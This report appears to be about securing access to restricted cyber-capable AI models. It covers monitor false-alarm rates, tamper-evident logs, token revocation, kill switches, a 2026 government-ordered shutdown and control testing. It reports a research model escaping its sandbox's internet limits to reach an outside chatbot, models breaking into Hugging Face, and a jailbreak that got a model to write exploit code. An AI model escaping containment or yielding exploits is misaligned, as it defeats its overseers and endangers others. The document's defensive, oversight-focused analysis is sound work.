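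where *p* is the share of users who are misusing the model, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. Cutting *f* to 0.1% leaves about 10 false alarms, so that 5 alerts in 15 are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 2,000. Good vetting makes the ratio worse, because it lowers *p*, although there is then less misuse to find.

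Published figures for a real monitor are fairly close to those in the example. Since June, Anthropic has had Claude assess a large share of its conversations for harm immediately after answering, and note the category, the priority and whether it refused. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this method caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations it caught 94%, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed, because the method was compared only with another classifier.

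Those rates apply to each conversation, not each user. If an honest analyst has 200 conversations in a month, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At that rate, roughly 8,700 of the 10,000 users would be flagged by the end of the month. A developer therefore can't treat one flagged conversation as grounds to suspect a person, and has to combine many signals first.

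The problem may well be worse among security professionals, whose legitimate work resembles an attack. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of them (an invented figure), it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for the same 5 misusers.

*SITO* (2026) measured the effect in a commercial service that screens text for harm. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18–36% of the service's flags would be correct in the three categories where it made any mistakes, which included bullying and social engineering. That 1% rate is 20 times the rate of misuse in the example of the 10,000 users. The service also missed about one in nine harmful English cases.

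Refused requests also trigger alerts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared conversations in which a model carried out a harmful request with matching ones in which it refused. One monitor ranked the harmful version higher in 561 of 582 pairs and tied on the rest, but it flagged 79% of the refusals. Counting these as false alarms makes sense for a public chatbot, where the refusal has prevented the harm. It is less clear for a restricted model, because an approved tester who keeps asking for help attacking a hospital should be contacted even if the model refuses every time.

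Authorisation records can clear many false alarms before anyone reads a conversation. If tickets explained 90 of the 100 false alarms in the example, about 5 of the remaining 15 alerts would be real. Anthropic did something similar after it found that contractors' conversations had run without its biological-weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model searched the stored transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests of the safeguards, which left 62.

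Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. This was sensible because a tester with a genuine assignment can also misuse the model, and could easily hide it if every alert with a matching ticket were dismissed.

### Logs that are missing, too short or altered

A monitor that checks only for harmful content can miss an intruder who does nothing harmful. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to escape detection, so its prompts would have contained little to flag. The person, device and credential fields in the logs might have revealed the intrusion, for example if a contractor's account was in use from several homes at once.

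In other cases the useful log existed but most customers did not have it. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read email at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found in a 2024 review that the State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a log of which mailbox items someone had opened. Microsoft included that log only in its premium auditing service, so a customer with a cheaper licence could not have set up the same alert.

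After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra cost and to keep standard audit logs for 180 days instead of 90. A company buying access to a restricted model can learn from this by asking, before it signs, which log fields its plan includes and how long the provider keeps them. It should then run a harmless test request and check whether the request appears in the logs.

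Microsoft had also kept some of its own records too briefly, and it never established how the hackers obtained the key. In September 2023 it suggested that they had taken it from an engineer's account, but said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its retention policies.

The electricity company can keep different fields for different periods. Prompts are the largest and most sensitive part of the record, so the company might delete them after 90 days and keep the other fields for two years. At 10,000 requests a day and one kilobyte per record, those other fields would take up about 3.7 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. They still show which employee tested which system, so the company should restrict who can read them.

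An intruder, or an administrator with something to hide, may try to edit the log. Tamper-evident storage does not prevent this but makes it detectable. A common method is a hash chain. When the company writes record rᵢ, it also computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the record before. If someone changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and correcting it would mean recomputing the 500 hashes after it as well.

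The hash chain is not enough by itself, because a program can recompute 500 hashes in an instant. The company also needs to regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot edit. If it does so every ten minutes, anyone who alters an older record will leave a mismatch, though they could still remove entries from the last few minutes. Anthropic says it applies this kind of protection to its own reviewers, who cannot suppress or modify the record made each time they open a customer's retained conversation.

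A hash chain also can't reveal a request that the company never logged, for instance because someone bypassed its gateway. Reviewers can find these requests by comparing the company's log with the developer's copy. If Anthropic's usage records show 10,212 requests for a day and the company's log has 10,198, someone should investigate the 14 missing requests.

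## Cutting off access quickly

Suppose an electricity company's log shows requests at 2 a.m. from the account of a maintenance engineer who is on holiday. The sender may have a browser session, a token, an API key or all three, and cancelling one usually leaves the others working.

### What to cut, and in what order

The company should start with whatever is doing harm now and finish with whatever would let the intruder back in:

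1. Stop running jobs. If an agent has started a scan on one of the company's machines, the scan carries on even after the agent loses the model.
2. End the sessions. Cancelling the engineer's passkey may not do this, because the service checks the passkey only at sign-in.
3. Cancel the access tokens that programs already hold.
4. Remove the means of renewing them. This may be a refresh token or a federation rule.
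5. Delete the API keys, including any that the intruder could have read or created.
6. Suspend the account. Suspending it is safer than deleting it, because investigators will need its name and history.
7. Close the vendor's connection, such as the virtual desktop the engineers use and any outside app linked to the account.

A company needs to cancel tokens and the means of renewing them at the same time. If four minutes pass between cancelling the tokens and removing the refresh token, the intruder can get a new one-hour token in the gap, so the company should cancel the tokens again afterwards. Many sign-in systems have a single command that suspends an account and ends its sessions. If the company has one, it should use it at once, then work through the list to find what the command missed.

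### Why a token can outlive its account

A self-contained token holds the user's identity, her permissions and an expiry time, all signed by the issuer. The service that receives it checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But if the issuer creates a one-hour token at 14:00 and an administrator deletes the account at 14:10, the service will accept the token until 15:00, because nothing in the token has changed.

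The simplest remedy is a shorter expiry. A ten-minute token would have stopped working by 14:10, and without the account nobody could renew it.

Another remedy is to check with the issuer on every request, using the method defined in RFC 7662, an internet standard from 2015. The service sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies with a field called `active`, set to true or false, and may add the user's name and rights. The deletion at 14:10 then takes effect on the next request.

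The drawback of checking every request with the authorisation server is the number of lookups. A script that sends ten requests a second would cause 36,000 in an hour. Caching each answer for 30 seconds cuts that to 120, but a cancelled token may then work for up to 30 seconds longer. If the authorisation server is down, the service must either refuse everyone or rely on out-of-date answers.

OpenAI introduced a similar central check for its own research jobs in November 2026. Each job gets an ID from a service called Control Room (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. A cache of recent answers to these checks can delay a stop by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero. If Control Room fails,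 all research jobs lose model output.

OpenAI put the check there because researchers write and change the code of their own jobs, so a stop button in that code might not work. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job's own program may keep running without the model. An agent's half-finished port scan could continue, so running jobs come first on the list above.

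The third remedy is for one system to alert another when something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in, approved final versions of two specifications for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send each other signed security messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the messages can report, such as a cancelled session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets the rules.

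These alerts can pass between companies. If malware shuts down the protection on the analyst's laptop, only the electricity company knows. With CAEP, the company's device-management system could alert the model provider within moments, and the provider could end her session without waiting for her next sign-in. But the provider decides how to react, and an alert can arrive late or not at all. Microsoft uses similar alerts in its sign-in service, Entra, and warns that they can take up to 15 minutes. Because Entra relies on these alerts, it lets some tokens last up to 28 hours, so a lost alert could leave access open for hours.

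| Remedy | Longest a cancelled token can still work | If the connection between the systems fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour expiry | 60 minutes | The token still expires on time |
| Ten-minute expiry | 10 minutes | The token still expires on time |
| Central check on each request | Until the next request | The service refuses everyone or takes a risk |
| Central check, answers kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | The same, once the stored answers run out |
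| Pushed alert, one-hour token | As long as the alert takes | The token works until it expires |

For a restricted model, the central check seems the best of these. The provider runs both the model and the system that issues its tokens, so the check can stay inside the company. A model also takes seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice a lookup of a few milliseconds. Pushed alerts would also be useful for facts that only the customer knows. Neither Anthropic's program page nor OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak mentions such alerts.

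### Adding up the exposure time

Exposure time has four parts:

E = T(detection) + T(decision) + T(propagation) + T(remaining token life).

Cutting off an intruder's access involves four delays. Detection is the time from the first unauthorised use until someone notices it. Decision is the time it takes to choose to act, and propagation is the time the change needs to reach every system. The last delay is the time any remaining token keeps working after that. It starts only when the intruder can no longer renew the token, and it is eliminated if the service checks every request centrally.

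The published figures mostly concern propagation:

| What is being changed or stopped | Published time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak access for an API project | Up to about 15 minutes | An owner saves the setting |
| Daybreak access for a workspace role | About 10 minutes | An administrator saves the setting |
| One of OpenAI's own research jobs | At most 35 seconds | Control Room receives the order to stop |

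At an assumed rate of three operations a second, an agent could carry out 2,700 operations in 15 minutes and 105 in 35 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to Daybreak, because OpenAI gives the 15 minutes as a guide for customers who change a setting, not as an emergency stop. A customer who needs to cut off access quickly should also delete the key. Control Room does not cover customers. According to Raj, OpenAI says its customer-facing systems can already take down a model deployment, though that would presumably cut off everyone using it.

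OpenAI's *Control Room* measures the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, and reaching that decision can take far longer. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around the internet restrictions in its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the timings. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

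OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A 35-second halt would have saved little time while people were unsure whether to use it. The electricity company could avoid similar confusion by naming in advance who may cut off access at night and stating that this person needs no further approval.

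The April incident, in which outsiders used Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, shows how much detection can matter. They reportedly started on 7 April, and the public learned of it on 21 April, 14 days or 336 hours later. If Anthropic found out only then, took an hour to decide and needed 15 minutes to spread the change (both invented), the exposure time would depend on the token's remaining life as follows:

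| Detection | Remaining token life | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 24 hours | 361 hours 15 minutes |
| 14 days | 1 hour | 338 hours 15 minutes |
| 14 days | 10 minutes | 337 hours 25 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 26 hours 15 minutes |

Replacing a one-hour token with a ten-minute one would have saved 50 minutes, or about 0.25% of the total. Noticing the group after one day would have saved 312 hours. Anthropic may have detected the group before the public knew, and the decision may have taken longer than an hour, but token life would still have made little difference.

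A token's lifetime matters more when detection is quick. If a monitor detects a theft in five minutes and automatically blocks renewal, but the stolen token still works for another hour, most of the exposure comes after detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployments. If that cuts detection time from days to minutes, shorter-lived tokens will become more useful.

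### Cancelling every token at once

Sometimes nobody knows which tokens a thief has, and the only safe choice is to cancel them all. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens for the Salesforce accounts its customers had let it use, where they kept records of their own customers.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that an intruder had stolen these tokens and used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from Salesforce accounts. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active access and refresh token for Drift. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Investigators later found that the intruder had been inside Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June, so there had been chances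 to catch the attack before it reached any customer.

Cancelling every Drift token also cut the connection for customers whose tokens the thief had never touched. But Salesloft could not tell which tokens were safe, and losing a chat tool does much less harm than having a customer database stolen. Because the tokens were labelled as belonging to Drift, Salesforce could cancel them without disconnecting its customers' other apps.

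The first round of cancellations also missed some routes. Drift had a separate email connection, and the intruder had used that connection's tokens on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked those tokens too. The stolen Salesforce records also contained passwords and cloud keys that customers had typed into support requests, and cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable these. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all.

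An app that connects many companies to a restricted model would present the same risk. The developer should record which app each token was issued to, so that it can cancel one vendor's tokens without cutting off everyone else. After a theft, customers should search their prompts and files for other secrets the thief may have read.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The largest cut-off of a restricted model so far followed a government order rather than a theft. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Bloomberg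 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the order came. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

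The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, the public model. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that hostile users could do the same.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model.

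Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus told his followers that people will eventually believe a developer that keeps calling its product a munition. Such warnings may explain the government's reaction, but they don't show that this jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could check its specific comparison with other models. On the published evidence, the order looks out of proportion to the flaw.

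Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Switched off | Switched off |
| 26 June | Still off | The government approves its return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Restored worldwide, with cloud platforms to follow | Restored, though Anthropic was still arranging access for more Glasswing partners |

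*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the first group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. They waited two weeks, and Fable's users waited 19 days. Anthropic also had to make its safeguards stricter, and the new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique flags more harmless coding requests than before. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

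The shutdown also affected the government's own specialists. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to the model. According to a US official quoted by *The Economist*'s defence editor, the agency's red teams lost it because their permission came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it took a defensive tool from the NSA, which hires only US citizens.

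To avoid a repeat, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to major new models and to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score a jailbreak's severity. The score would reflect how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed score could help a government decide faster whether a jailbreak is severe enough to act on at once or minor enough to leave to the developer.

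### Recording the right facts in advance

A provider can cut off a group of users only if its records show who belongs to the group. Different emergencies call for different facts:

| Instruction | Fact needed about each user or token | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off everyone from one maintenance firm | The user's employer | The customer |
| Cut off one coding app | The app that holds the token | The provider |
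| Cut off everyone with a faulty model of security key | The key's make and model | Whoever registered the key |
| Cut off all foreign nationals | Nationality | Employers, for some of their staff |

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused model output for research runs that could execute code. It didn't have to stop every run because it had a record of which ones could execute code. OpenAI also refuses two security key models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, for individual Daybreak accounts. Because it checks a key's model at registration, it could apply a similar rule to a key model later found to be faulty.

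Nationality is harder to establish. Anthropic could hardly have collected it on a Friday evening from the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable. Collecting it might have been possible for Mythos, which had far fewer users, but Anthropic had approved organisations, and their administrators had chosen the users. The partial restoration of access on 26 June was by organisation, which Anthropic knew.

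Anthropic's current identity checks would not fully solve the problem. Under its rules of 6 October 2026, an individual can verify their identity with a driver's licence, and most American licences don't show citizenship. Anthropic also doesn't check the colleagues whom a company's administrator adds later. A second order like the one in June would probably affect many of the same people.

Collecting everyone's nationality just in case is risky, because a list of foreign staff is sensitive and a company that keeps one may be tempted to leave those people out of security work altogether. It would be less intrusive for the employer to keep the record and for its sign-in system to send the provider a yes or no, and only if an order required it. But the government would have to accept the employer's word, and in June there was no time to arrange that.

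In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find out which users, business units and countries had access, and to look for indirect routes such as internal tools, agents and outside vendors. A vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it. The firm also suggested recording when access ended and which model replaced it. An inventory of users and access routes would also help after a theft.

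### Cutting off the wrong people

A provider that cuts off access faster has less time to find out whether the user is misusing the model. In the earlier example of a monitor that watches 10,000 users, only about 5 of 105 alerts were real. Suspending every flagged user immediately would cut off about 20 honest users for each one who was misusing the model.

Whether that is worth doing depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a suspension prevents and *C* the cost of suspending an honest user. Suspension makes sense when

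qH > (1 − q)C.

With 5 real alerts in 105, *H* has to be more than 20 times *C*. A ten-minute pause while someone looks for a matching ticket may easily pass this test, because it barely disrupts an honest analyst's work. A week's suspension lasts about 1,000 times as long and needs much stronger evidence, so a provider should pause access quickly but take longer to decide whether to revoke it. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how many false alarms have led Control Room to stop a job, so outsiders can't judge how well it manages this trade-off even with its own research.

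A provider can also restrict a customer's access without ending it. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" a customer's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Narrowing could mean moving a red team down to Defense Access during an investigation, where the team could still respond to incidents but would lose help with exploit development. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion, and its program page describes no separate appeal for a customer whose access it has withdrawn.

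When an individual loses Daybreak access, OpenAI sends her a notice that may identify the requirement she no longer meets. Even a change of subscription plan can be the cause. She keeps her ordinary ChatGPT account and existing conversations. But fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore her Daybreak access, and a new application may fail.

This is harsh for someone who has let a setting lapse. A new review makes sense if a thief may have changed the settings, but if a user's plan has lapsed, OpenAI could restore her access as soon as she pays. Users OpenAI cut off by mistake, like those affected by the Daybreak Blue verification fault, have an even stronger claim to quick restoration. In a fair appeal, the user would at least learn what kind of evidence counted against her, someone who had not made the first decision would hear the case, and there would be a deadline.

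Anthropic's user limit counts administrators, so a company can wrongly lose access even when no one suspects misuse. Suppose the electricity company has Red Team Access with 70 testers and five administrators, which puts it exactly at the limit of 75. If, during an attack, it adds a sixth administrator to fix a billing problem, the count rises to 76 and every workspace loses the program's access until the company removes someone. Read literally, the rule also applies to workspaces that have only Defense Access.

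An intruder who controlled one administrator's account could trigger this rule on purpose by adding another administrator, which would take the model away from the defenders trying to respond. Anthropic could prevent this by withholding the program from only the 76th person. The current rule gives customers a strong reason to stay within the limit, but the penalty seems far too severe for what may be a clerical mistake. Until the rule changes, companies should leave a few places empty and allow only one or two people to appoint administrators.

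### Emergency access for defenders

Companies often keep an emergency account, or break-glass account, for when normal sign-in fails. The electricity company could lock the account's hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open. Each use would alert the whole security team, and access would end automatically after a few hours. The account needs this much protection because it bypasses the usual checks, which would make it attractive to a thief.

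Such an account helps if the company's own sign-in system breaks, but not if the provider has cut off the whole organisation, because it belongs to that organisation. Neither Anthropic's program page nor OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes a way for a customer under attack to regain access quickly. OpenAI could offer one without letting support staff overrule its checks, for example by letting a second approved person at the company vouch for a colleague, with close monitoring for the next day.

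In June, no emergency account for Mythos would have worked, because Anthropic had turned off the model itself. Customers needed another model, which may have been good enough for routine work, since weaker models could find all the flaws in the Amazon report. But teams that relied on Mythos for their hardest problems had no equal substitute from Anthropic.

A company that wants a replacement has to arrange it before an emergency, because Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are slow and Mythos becomes available on cloud platforms only about five business days after approval. The company could seek approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI, or sign a contract with a security firm that already has access. Greenberg Traurig warned that moving work to another model may require the company to review data rules and promises to customers again. The electricity company would do better to settle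 those questions with its lawyers before an attack.

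## Testing whether the controls work

An administrator at the electricity company has told Anthropic that the company replaces its API keys every week, but perhaps nobody has looked at the keys since then. The company needs to find out whether its access controls work before an intruder does. How much it can trust each control depends on who checked it and how.

### Declared, audited and enforced controls

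A self-declared control is one the customer says is in place. An audited control is one for which an outsider has examined evidence that it worked, usually a sample of past records. A technically enforced control is one where the provider's system refuses access if the customer doesn't meet the condition.

The administrator could declare that the seven-day limit on keys is in place, an auditor could check it by comparing the creation and deletion dates of 25 old keys, or the provider's console could enforce it by refusing to activate a workspace that allows longer-lived keys.

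In late 2026, the main published requirements of the two programs were as follows:

| Type of control | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | Phishing-resistant sign-in, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks, advance approval of each test | Phishing-resistant sign-in for organisations, internal use only, authorised targets only |
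| Audited | A security certificate or audit report, as one option for in-house red teams; an accreditation, as one option for testing firms | None published |
| Enforced by the provider | User limits, API key settings, no access from the default workspace | Hardware keys for individuals, allowed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API, no access from default projects |

A provider can enforce a control for one customer but accept another customer's statement that it is in place. OpenAI checks an individual's hardware key, but in May 2026 it let organisations attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication. Single sign-on itself is hard to classify as enforced or self-declared. OpenAI tells Daybreak Red customers to enforce it and verifies the "required security setup" before anyone can use GPT-6 Cyber, but its help pages don't explain what that check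 involves or whether OpenAI repeats it.

Audits play a small part in either program. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic can prove that it has a security program by submitting an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or evidence of a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. The company writes its annual report itself, so it can reach the Red Team tier without any outside audit of its security.

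Enforced controls are the strongest of the three, but they need testing too. OpenAI's faulty identity check for Daybreak Blue was an enforced control.

### What a security certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate applies only to the scope written on it, which may be a single office or product.

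An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report. A Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

Suppose the electricity company has a SOC 2 Type II report on its billing system for the year to 30 June 2026. The report may show that people promptly lost access to that system when they left the company, which is some evidence of good habits. It doesn't cover access to Mythos 5.2, because the company set up that workspace in October and the auditor didn't examine it.

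SOC 2 also lets a company exclude a supplier's controls from the audit, as long as the report states this. If the firm that maintains the nightly script is excluded, the auditor has not tested how that firm's engineers sign in. A reader should check the scope, the dates, the excluded suppliers and the failures before relying on the report.

The quality of the audit matters as well. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 evidence. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance.

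For some items, Anthropic accepts a page on the applicant's own website that lists its certificate. The full report would be better evidence because a reviewer could see what the auditor tested. Certificates can also need replacing. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM, the tool through which hackers reached Mercor, is getting recertified for both standards and looking for independent auditors to check the results.

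### Six tests and their pass marks

The company can learn more about its access controls by trying to break them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's program rules don't set pass marks for such tests, so the pass marks below are suggestions.

| Test | What the company does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a request | Picks a request at random and looks for who sent it and who approved the work | A named person and a matching ticket that predates the request, within one working day |
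| Remove a contractor | Disables a test account, set up like a departed contractor's, while it is in use | Every route to the model fails within 15 minutes |
| Present an expired key | Sends the same request just before and just after the key expires | The request works before and fails after, and the log identifies the key |
| Fail a device check | Turns off malware protection on a spare laptop during a session | Access ends by the next scheduled check, and someone receives an alert |
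| Plant a decoy credential | Leaves a key that nobody should use where a thief might look, then has a tester use it | The person on duty reports a suspected theft within 15 minutes |
| Cut off a vendor | Asks the person on duty, without warning, to end one vendor's access | The vendor's last successful request comes within 30 minutes, and no other team loses access |

The company should pick the request to trace from the provider's records if it can get them, because its own log won't include a request that bypassed its gateway. The investigator should not ask colleagues who sent the request, because in a real theft the person named in the log may know nothing about it. If a script sent the request, the investigator should find both the script's owner and whoever last changed the script.

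In the contractor test, the account should have a browser session open and a program running. If a tester sends a harmless request through each every ten seconds, the last successful request shows when access ended to within ten seconds. The control could fail this test if the service accepts an hour-long token without rechecking it. The company should then shorten the token's life or accept that cutting off access can take up to an hour. It should also compare its suppliers' lists of recent leavers with the log to check that no requests were made from their accounts after they left.

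The successful request before the key expires matters because, without it, the later failure might be due to a wrong address or a disabled workspace rather than expiry. Where Anthropic already bans API keys, the company can create an empty workspace that allows them and confirm that the program stays inactive there.

The device test needs a laptop with no sensitive data on it. If the company checks laptops every hour through a gateway, access should end within an hour. If access continues until the next sign-in, the company is checking devices only at sign-in.

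A decoy key must be useless to a real thief. It could belong to an empty workspace with no access to the restricted model and a very low spending limit. Placing a different decoy in each location, including the vendor's systems if the vendor agrees, would show where a thief had been. The tester has to use the decoy, because a lack of alerts might only mean that no thief has found it. The company should tell one contact at the provider beforehand, so that the provider doesn't suspend the whole account over a staged theft.

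During the vendor drill, someone should record when the call came, when the person on duty decided to act, when the change took effect and when the last request succeeded. These times show which part of the exposure time to shorten. A tester inside the vendor's environment should keep sending requests throughout to check whether an old token still works. The vendor should confirm that it has stopped any running jobs. The drill is most useful at night or on a weekend, when the usual staff are away.

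OpenAI's setup guide includes a test that approved users can get help. The customer asks the model for a local demonstration of a known flaw. The customer should also run a test from a project without approval. OpenAI warns that a refusal doesn't prove that access is missing, because some safeguards still apply to approved users. The tester should therefore request a model that only approved projects can use, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and look for an access error. This test might have exposed the weakness that reportedly let outsiders reach Mythos Preview by changing a model name.

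### What 59 successful traces show

One successful trace could be luck. If a share *p* of all requests can't be traced, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, the chance that every trace is clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A company with a failure rate of 5% or more would therefore get 59 clean traces less than one time in 20, which is what it means to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. With 58 traces the chance is just over 5%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the claim.

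A failure rate of 5% is still high. If the company sends 10,000 requests a day, it would leave 500 of them without a name. Stronger claims need much larger samples:

| Traces without a failure | Failure rate they rule out, at 95% confidence | Untraceable requests a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% or more | 500 |
| 299 | 1% or more | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | 10 |

The company should decide in advance what to do about a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 traces to support the same 5% claim. If the company instead kept drawing new samples of 59 until one had no failures, it would eventually pass whatever its true failure rate was.

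The sample must also be random. If the investigator picks requests from the analyst's working hours, the result doesn't apply to the nightly script. Even a random sample may contain few requests from people. If the script sends 9,000 of the 10,000 daily requests, about 53 of the 59 traces will lead to the script and only about six to people. A company that wants to make a claim about its staff should draw a separate sample of their requests.

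Tracing a sample is a poor way to catch an intruder. If an intruder sent 20 of the 10,000 requests, a sample of 59 would have an 11% chance of including any of them. The decoy and the monitoring of unusual use are better ways to catch one.

### Leaving out one vendor

Suppose 800 of the 10,000 requests come from the maintenance firm's virtual desktop, where the engineers share one login, so nobody can trace them to a person. The company draws its 59 requests only from its own workspaces, traces them all and reports a failure rate below 5%. The true rate is 8% overall and 100% at the maintenance firm.

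A larger sample from the same workspaces would not help, because it would still include no traces from the vendor. The probability of seeing no failures in zero traces is (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 whatever the value of *p*. The result is therefore no evidence about the vendor's environment, since it would be the same whether none of the vendor's requests failed or all of them did.

If the company had drawn its sample from all 10,000 requests, the chance of missing the vendor would have been below 1%. But the sample would have included only about five vendor requests, and even if all five had passed, the company could have ruled out only failure rates of about 45% or more. To make the 5% claim about the vendor, the company needs 59 traces from the vendor's traffic alone.

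An outside penetration tester is harder to include because its requests appear under its own account. In its announcement of the partner program, OpenAI says that safeguards for partners' work "can include" logging and defined testing scopes, depending on the job. A client should therefore require both in the contract, along with the right to have the firm trace a sample the client chooses. Otherwise, the client should list that environment as untested in its results.

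### What outside reviewers have found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) is an outside assessment of 12 published safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

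Several criteria concern containment, which here means the security that stops someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment targets described in words | 50% | 10% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| Measurable containment targets | 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Proof that containment meets its targets | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% (Amazon) |
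| Outside verification of containment | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

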